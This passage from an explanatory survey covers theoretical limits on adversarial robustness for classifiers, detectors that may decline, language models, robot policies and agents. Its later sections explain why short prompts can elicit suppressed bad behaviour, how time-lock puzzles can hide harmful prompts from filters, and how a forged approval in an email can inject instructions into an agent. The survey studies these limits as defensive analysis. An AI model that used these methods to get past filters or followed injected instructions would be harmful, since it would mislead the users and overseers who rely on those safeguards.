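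A high Lipschitz constant is also weak evidence of vulnerability, because the steep part of the function may be far from any real input. For a classifier it can be meaningless, since multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes L ten times as large but changes no label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced L with the average distance from an input to the nearest change of label. They assume that even the best classifier in the class makes some errors. A classifier whose training error is noticeably lower than the best classifier's error rate has an average distance of at most about √(p/(mn)), so it again takes on the order of mn parameters to keep this distance from shrinking. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

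### How large a network for photographs?

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training digits. Robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If every one of the 784 pixels counts as a dimension, the law predicts 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million parameters, which is more than the experiments needed. But the pixels in a digit don't all vary independently. If digits vary in 15 to 150 effective directions, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters.

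For ImageNet, which has 14 million pictures, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. By this estimate, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that had been trained for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion. They raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because networks were too small, but they call the whole comparison "highly speculative".

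The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With that value, the same formula gives 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed.

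## Does it help to let the classifier decline?

The impossibility theorems assume that the classifier labels every input, and using more data or larger networks doesn't change that. A spam filter could instead hold a doubtful message for a person to read. Shafahi and colleagues noted that an image classifier could likewise return "don't know", but that an attacker could then alter images to get that result.

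### What an attacker gains by forcing refusals

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses "detector" to mean a classifier that may refuse to give a label. A detector withstands an attack on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within the budget, either gives the right label or refuses. As in the attack game of Garg and colleagues, refusing x itself counts as an error, but refusing an altered version does not.

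This definition suits a spam filter, since a spammer gains little from a message that ends up in a review queue. It suits a car badly, because if a sticker makes the car's camera refuse to read a stop sign, the defence still counts as successful. Some attackers may even want refusals, for example to overwhelm the people who review them.

Concentration of measure makes refusals as easy to force as errors. If inputs have 10,000 independent coordinates and a detector refuses 1% of ordinary inputs, an attacker can get at least 99% of inputs refused by changing at most 304 coordinates in each.

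### A detector at budget r gives a classifier at r/2

If computing time doesn't matter, the option to refuse is worth at most a factor of two in the budget. Tramèr proves this by turning any detector that is robust at budget r into a classifier that labels everything and is at least as robust at r/2. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
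2. If it refuses, search the inputs within r/2 of z for one that the detector does label, and output that label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose the detector withstands attacks of size r on x, and the attacker moves x to z, a distance of at most r/2. The search in step 2 always finds an input, because x itself lies within r/2 of z and the detector labels it. Any input the search finds is within r/2 of z and therefore within r of x, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect t errors can correct t/2.

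The search makes this classifier impractical. For a CIFAR-10 picture and r = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels within r/2, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidate pictures. If the detector is a neural network, no known method is sure to find a suitable one in reasonable time. The construction needs no extra training data, though, so limits on what any classifier can learn from m examples also apply to detectors, at twice the budget. The trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues, for instance, holds for detectors at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12 instead of 0.06. (Tramèr's text halves the budget at this point, but the theorem doubles it.)

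Conversely, a classifier that is robust at r/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at r. The detector gives the classifier's label, but refuses any input that has a differently labelled input within r/2. If an attacker moves x by up to r and the detector still answers, then the point halfway between the two inputs has the same label as the altered one. That point is within r/2 of x, so the label is right. (Tramèr states this for every distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which doesn't exist when the budget is a single flip in Hamming distance.) The detector tolerates twice the change, but is less accurate on ordinary inputs. If the top RobustBench model really withstands all attacks of 8/255 on 73.71% of pictures, the resulting detector withstands 16/255 on the same share, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures falls from 93.68% to 73.71%.

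The earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means −2 and +2 shows that refusing can gain the full factor of two in perturbation size. The best detector refuses every input between −r/2 and r/2. This interval is r wide, so an attacker can't move an input from one side of it to the other. The robust error is therefore Φ(r/2 − 2), and Tramèr's reduction shows that no detector can achieve a lower one.

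| Budget r | Least robust error, no refusals | Least robust error, refusals allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detection defences, comparing each with the best existing classifier at half the budget. The table shows five of the defences' claims alongside the best classifiers as of about 2021.

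| Pictures and budget | Claimed accuracy with refusals, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 of 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 defences implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned this. The MNIST claim can't be right, because a budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. The CIFAR-10 claim at 20/255 would still be a breakthrough in 2026, because it implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, more than the top RobustBench model reaches even at the smaller budget of 8/255. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks not adapted to the detector, and other researchers later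 broke many of these detectors.

The implied classifiers are extremely slow, and Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computing time would make robustness possible. He thinks it unlikely, since adversarial training seems to lack data rather than computing power. Defences with mathematical proofs give some support to the factor of two. One classifier provably withstands changes of 4/255 on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and a separately developed detector provably withstands changes of 8/255 on 37%. For changes twice these sizes, the figures are 33% and 32%.

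### Arbitrary test inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the budget and lets the attacker submit any input. If a classifier mislabels even one picture, the attacker can submit it a thousand times, and the classifier gets the whole batch wrong. A refusal rule chosen in advance doesn't help if the picture looks normal by itself. The learner therefore has to see the test inputs, without their labels, before deciding which ones to refuse.

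The learner first trains a classifier h on m labelled examples. Nature then draws m new inputs from the same distribution, and the attacker, who knows h and the learner's algorithm, replaces as many of them as they like. The true rule must belong to a class of VC dimension d, and the attacker can't change it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner mislabels at most a share ε* of the test inputs and refuses at most a share ε* of the inputs that nature drew, where

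ε* = √(2d·log₂(2m)/m) + log₂(1/δ)/m.

With d = 10, a million examples and δ = 1%, this is about 2%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The algorithm, called Rejectron, looks for test inputs that the training data leave undecided:

1. Choose an h from the class that fits all the training examples.
2. Among the candidates that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still awaiting a label.
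3. If they disagree on more than a share ε* of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and label the rest with h.

The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε* of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm could not stop. The algorithm never refuses a training example. A class of VC dimension d offers only a limited number of ways to choose a refusal region, so such a region is unlikely to miss all m training examples and still contain many new inputs from the same distribution.

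The attacker can get every altered input refused, but has little power over other people's inputs. If the attacker replaces 30% of the batch, the untouched inputs that the learner refuses still make up at most ε* of the whole batch. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, by refusing inputs, the method could withhold correct labels more often from groups that are rare in the training data.

The guarantee requires more data than ordinary learning. Halving ε* takes slightly more than four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many for halving the ordinary error rate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, keeping errors and refusals below ε requires on the order of d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs. The guarantee is weaker when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one errs on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals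 both stay below about 3.5%.

Rejectron can also take a lot of computing time. It runs fewer than 1/ε* rounds, and each round calls a training algorithm once to find the candidate with the fewest errors on artificial data. In this data, the remaining test inputs carry the opposite of h's labels, and each training example counts m + 1 times. Usually no candidate fits such data perfectly, and finding the best one is intractable in the worst case, even for half-spaces.

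In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues let an attacker find one misclassified example of each letter and submit 3,000 nearly identical copies. They compared a simplified version of their method with SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse from training data alone. SelectiveNet worked well on capital letters it had never seen, but the copies fooled it. The simplified method, which needs a batch of test inputs, trained a second classifier to tell them from training inputs and refused any that clearly belonged to the test set. This kept both errors and refusals low. Montasser points to later extensions, two of them from 2026, in which an attacker injects inputs into a sequence.

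### Detecting an attack or correcting for it

A defender who sees a suspicious batch could also work out better answers instead of refusing. Gluch and Goldwasser compared these options in 2025, in an earlier version of the paper by Gluch and colleagues on transferable attacks. In their setup, the defender publishes a model f, keeps some information secret, and receives a batch of inputs from a polynomial-time attacker. Detection lets the defender only flag the batch or let f's answers stand, while mitigation also lets it replace the answers.

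For classification, the two are equivalent up to constant factors. A defender who can compute better answers can also detect attacks, by flagging any batch on which the new answers differ too often from f's. Each input has only one right label, so two sets of answers that are both mostly right must mostly agree. (A mitigating defender may still flag a batch, so this doesn't turn a detector into a classifier that labels everything.)

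In a generative task, where an input can have many acceptable answers, two good sets of answers may differ completely. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed such a task that has a defence by mitigation but none by detection. Each input contains a number k and a short proof that there are k different digital signatures of a fixed message. An acceptable answer is a proof for at least k + √k signatures. Every unencrypted training example supplies one signature, so the number of examples limits the size of k that the model can handle. Natural inputs rarely have a large k, and half of them are encrypted so that anyone can compute on them without being able to read them.

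Suppose the model was trained with 10,000 signatures. An attacker can start with k = 1 and feed each of the model's answers back as the next input. Within about 200 rounds, this produces an input that the model can't answer. The attacker then encrypts that input, and no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one, however many fresh examples the detector draws. A mitigating defender can still answer correctly by collecting about 200 more signatures after the batch arrives, because the attacker can't forge the signatures needed to reach a harder input.

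The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools are secure: signatures, encryption that allows computing on hidden data, and short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true. In October 2026, Gluch and colleagues showed that, for some generative tasks, a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input is strictly stronger than every defence that commits to a fixed model. This result needs further assumptions, including that some problems can't be solved faster with more processors. It also means that an attacker with more computing power than the defender, but less than the square of it, may have no attack that works against every defender.

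### Which limits refusal removes

Refusal helps most when ordinary data don't determine the labels of altered inputs. In the earlier example, the first two bits of every ordinary input are equal, and either could be the label. A detector that refuses every input whose first two bits differ is never wrong and never refuses an ordinary input.

Letting the classifier decline can greatly reduce the data it needs. For half-spaces and Gaussian inputs in 10,000 dimensions, a learner that must always answer needs at least about 7 × 10²⁰ examples to reach 50% robust error at an ℓ2 budget of 10. If the learner may decline, the bound of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that 53 million training examples and as many test inputs are enough to keep wrong answers to 10% and refusals of ordinary inputs to 10%, at any budget. The attacker may still cause the classifier to refuse most of the altered inputs.

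Letting the classifier decline shifts the limits that come from the classes themselves but does not remove them. If ten classes share the cube of possible pictures equally, an ℓ2 budget of 1.25 is enough to defeat any classifier on 99% of the pictures in at least nine of them. For a classifier that can decline, the corresponding budget is at most 2.5, which is still small compared with the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points.

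Tramèr's factor of two applies only to detectors that withstand every altered input, including those that nobody could find in practice. It doesn't apply to the signature construction of Garg and colleagues, where forged signatures exist but are too hard to compute. The reduction also doesn't extend proofs that robust learning is computationally hard to detectors, since a fast detector would yield only a slow classifier. Refusing can still fail on these computationally hard tasks. In the task that Degwekar and colleagues built from a pseudorandom function, the attacker flips the bit that states the label. A fast detector without the secret key can't tell the result from an ordinary input, so it can't refuse one without refusing the other.

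## Do the limits carry over to language models and agents?

The theorems about concentration and overlapping classes concern classifiers with inputs of a fixed length. A language model reads and writes text of any length, and an agent is a language model that can also act, for example by sending emails or moving a robot arm. The concentration theorems don't apply directly to either. Since 2023, theorists have proved other limits for these systems, often from assumptions that are harder to check.

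### What changes when the input is text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The bound of about √n changes under Hamming distance requires independent coordinates, but tokens depend heavily on one another. This dependence can eliminate concentration. Suppose 1% of the messages sent to a chatbot are in Welsh, and the chatbot gives wrong answers only to those. An attacker who starts from an English message has to replace nearly every word to reach an error.

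There is also no agreed measure of a small change to a text. Hamming distance compares texts position by position, so adding one word at the beginning can change every position. Counting an insertion as one change would fix that, but inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question, while a complete rewording can leave it the same. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) points out that text is discrete, unlike pixel values. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, add that people notice any change to a prompt, so there is no natural size below which a change is invisible. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as 1 minus the greatest risk from any attack in a permitted family, so someone must first choose the family.

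The theorems also assume that the attacker starts from a random input and may only alter it. This fits someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign, but a person typing to a chatbot writes the whole message and could, for example, write it in Welsh from the start. For chatbots, whether errors exist and how hard they are to find therefore matter more than whether most messages are close to one.

Developers of language models worry more about forbidden outputs than wrong labels, but this difference is less of an obstacle to carrying over the limits, because the general concentration theorem works for any undesirable set of inputs. That set could contain, for example, every prompt that leads to a forbidden output with a probability above 1%. However, nobody has proved that real prompts are concentrated under some distance that matters.

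### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, limited the attacker by the length of the prompt instead of by distance. They treat a language model as a probability distribution P over texts and write it as a mixture,

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. The number α (no longer the concentration function) is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem has two conditions:

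- Whatever the prompt, sentences from P₋ have an average score of at most γ, a negative number.
- However long a text from P₋ already is, the logarithm of its next sentence's probability is higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β on average.

Then a prompt of about

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β

sentences exists that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

The proof applies Bayes' rule. A prompt more probable under P₋ than under P₊ raises the weight of P₋ in whatever the model writes next. With α = 10⁻⁸ and β = 5, the odds in favour of P₋ start at 1 to 100 million, and each sentence can multiply them by about 148. They reach roughly 1 to 31 after three sentences, 5 to 1 after four and 700 to 1 after five, at which point the model behaves almost exactly like P₋. If the bad component were another 100 million times rarer, the attacker would need only about four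 more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to three common safeguards. If the developer puts a fixed text encouraging good behaviour before every prompt, the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies counteract the attacker's text, so the attacker has to write more in total. If the system generates several answers and returns the best-behaved one, the extra length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. For 1,000 answers and β = 5, the attacker needs 1.4 extra sentences.

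"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" tests its theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so the experiment used a copy trained to misbehave in place of P₋, the badly behaved component. The chat model came to resemble the copy after about three sentences, as the formula predicted from the measured values. β measures how easily the badly behaved component can be distinguished from the rest. Its estimated value was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before training on human feedback. The paper conjectures that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish.

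The measurements are not fully consistent. The estimate of β used the unmodified chat model as P₊, and the difference between that model and the misbehaving copy stayed at about 20 or more. The test of the prediction used the chat model as the whole mixture, and the difference fell towards zero. The same pair of models can't produce both results under the same conditions, so details such as prompt format must have affected the results.

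### How far the mixture argument reaches

Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour that a model has a non-zero probability of showing, which is too broad without the second condition. If a model misbehaves in each sentence with probability 10⁻⁸, independently of everything before it, no prompt can make the misbehaviour more likely. The theorem requires bad behaviour to come in a persistent form that the model can infer from the prompt and continue.

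*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) fits a formula based on Bayesian updating to how models respond as the number of examples in a prompt grows. The formula accurately predicted when behaviours suppressed by training would return, both in small GPT-2 models and in larger models trained to follow instructions. This is some evidence for Bayesian updating as the mechanism in the behaviours tested, but it doesn't show that every behaviour works this way.

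The theorem is information-theoretic, so it shows that an adversarial prompt exists but doesn't bound the time needed to find it. It doesn't cover models with a separate filter on their inputs or outputs, or models that restrict prompts to a short enough length. Its score also depends only on the next sentence, which is a poor measure of harm in a long answer.

Su and colleagues dropped the single-sentence model and looked for something closer to the theorems about images. They divide a prompt into a topic and the wording around it, and the attacker may change only the wording. For a harmful topic there are N possible responses, and the model's output is a list of N probabilities. An output counts as harmful if the harmful responses have a total probability of at least p. If the attacker can shift the list by up to r, the chance of success is at least

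1 − V·(1 − Φ(a + r√(N − 1))),

where a grows with the share of responses that are harmful. V is the peak density of safe outputs that the attacker cannot make harmful, relative to an even spread over all possible lists. The chance is over the randomness of training.

This is the sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applied to outputs instead of inputs, and it has the same weakness. With N = 1,001, a = 0 and r = 0.1, the bound is empty once V exceeds about 1,300. If training always gives one refusal at least half the probability, and the outputs are otherwise spread evenly, V is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem also assumes that rewording can shift the output by r in a harmful direction, which is most of what we want to find out. The analysis still suggested a change to training that lowered the average attack success rate in one benchmark from 42% to 37%.

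### Robots that act on pictures

Small perturbations matter again when a model takes camera images as input. A vision-language-action model takes an image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movement. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, May 2026) proves a bound on such models in terms of mutual information.

The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. It equals H(A) − H(A|B), where the entropy H(A) is the average of −ln(probability) over the values of A, and H(A|B) is the entropy left once B is known. Two copies of the same fair coin toss have a mutual information of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), while two separate tosses have zero.

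Let X be the robot's input, δ the attacker's change and X̃ the altered input. Let A be the robot's action on X, Ã its action on X̃, and A* the action an expert would take. Then

I(A*; A) + I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ) ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃).

Tai calls the first term capability and the next two robustness. The proof bounds the terms one by one:

1. I(A*; A) is at most H(A*), because nothing can remove more uncertainty about A* than there is.
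2. I(A; Ã) is at most I(X; X̃), because the robot computes A from X and Ã from X̃, and processing data cannot create information.
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting I(A; δ) cannot increase the total.

Capability and robustness each have their own upper limit, and a policy could reach both at once. Tai gives an example of this, in which the correct action is to repeat the input and the perturbation is independent noise. So despite the paper's title, the inequality does not establish that making a robot more robust has to make it less capable.

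The bound held in all 308 tests, but it is a proved inequality, so the tests mainly check the estimates. Of these tests, 252 used an artificial Gaussian model instead of the robot, so that every term had an exact formula. Most of the others used OpenVLA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. For OpenVLA-7B at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, capability and robustness added up to about 8 nats, while the limit was about 3,900 nats. A tighter version of the bound uses the output of the model's image encoder instead of the picture. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, where capability was 7.5 nats.

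| ℓ∞ budget | Robustness, in nats | Tighter limit on the sum, in nats | Successful runs, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 | 215 | 5 |
| 4/255 | 1.35 | 161 | 4 |
| 8/255 | 1.37 | 114 | 2 |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 85 | 0 |

The tighter limit is still far above the sum. It is also only an estimate, because the formula assumes the perturbation is independent Gaussian noise, but the attacks were tailored to each picture.

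A bigger problem is that measured robustness rose slightly as the robot went from succeeding in most runs to failing in all of them. Mutual information measures whether the attacked action depends on the original one, not whether the two are the same. If a single fixed pattern made a robot open its gripper whenever it should close it, and vice versa, I(A; Ã) would be as high as possible. A robot that always made the same movement would score zero, although no attack could affect it. The bound doesn't limit the success rate under attack, which a useful bound for robots would have to do.

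### Filters outside the model

Developers often add a filter that checks or rewrites prompts before the model reads them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that a rewriting filter cannot have three properties at once: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts stay unchanged, and every rewritten prompt is safe. They assume that prompts form a connected space, with no gaps, and that a prompt is safe when its danger score, which varies continuously, is below a threshold. If the filter is continuous and leaves all safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave unchanged some prompts exactly at the threshold, which are not safe. The proof holds however much computing power the filter has, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

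The basic result is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose prompts are points between 0 and 1, the danger score is the position, and the threshold is 0.5. A filter that moves everything above 0.5 down to 0.5 fails only because 0.5 itself doesn't count as safe. Moving points down to 0.49 instead makes every output safe, and the only safe prompts it changes are those between 0.49 and 0.5. Under a stronger theorem, some prompts stay strictly above the threshold after filtering, but only if the danger score rises faster in some direction than the filter can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues also list defenses the theorems don't cover, including filters that reject prompts, filters on outputs, and changes to the model's training. Text prompts are also discrete, and the version of the result for finite sets shows only that a complete filter must give some different prompts the same rewrite, which any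 standard refusal message does.

Filters that reject harmful content face a computational limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs language models for which no filter much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The construction relies on time-lock puzzles, cryptographic puzzles that hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The model has time to do this computation, but the filter doesn't. A filter with unlimited time could solve the puzzle, so the harmful prompts are detectable in principle. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to every polynomial-time filter and needs only one-way functions. Another theorem covers filters on outputs, for cases where judging harm is hard.

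Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. Their theorem shows this only for some models, which they admit may behave in a contrived way, and no one has shown that models in use are like these. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real thefts. They also point out that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be made safe. This last point is a fair practical objection to relying on filters alone, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

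Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue more broadly that no perfect detector of successful attacks can exist. Their proof is modelled on undecidability, the impossibility of solving certain problems with any algorithm, however long it runs. This third kind of limit would hold even with complete information and unlimited time. It barely constrains a fixed model with a maximum prompt length, because the number of possible prompts is finite and a huge table could list the right verdict for each. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents theorems for any system, agents included, that contains information it must not reveal. Such a limit has to assume that the system remains useful, because a system that refuses every request reveals nothing.

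### An agent that cannot check what it reads

The argument about overlapping classes carries over to agents most directly. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) discusses an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, it must approve the refund with the same probability p. The attack then succeeds with probability p and the agent blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p, so the two failure rates add up to 100%. Similarly, a classifier must be wrong about a cat or a dog when an attacker can turn both into the same picture.

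This limit is information-theoretic because more computing power doesn't help the agent. More information does help, and the agent could get it by asking the user, checking a signature or looking up the approval in the department's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that indistinguishable situations always exist, since that depends on which checks are available. They expect such situations to become more common as agents work with less supervision. How much these situations matter also depends on how common attacks are. If one such email in a thousand is false, an agent that always pays is rarely wrong, but attackers can raise that proportion by sending more false emails.

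A system can also avoid relying on the model's judgement. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that one rule protects an agent against a restricted class of injected instructions. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, it permanently loses the tools that those instructions could misuse. The guarantee covers attacks that trigger single tool calls on a schedule fixed in advance, and within that class it holds however the model behaves. It doesn't cover a model that inspects a secret to determine when to follow the instructions, tools whose replies depend on the request, or an untrusted planner. In the refund example, the rule would also block refunds with real approval if payment is one of the tools the agent loses after reading the email.
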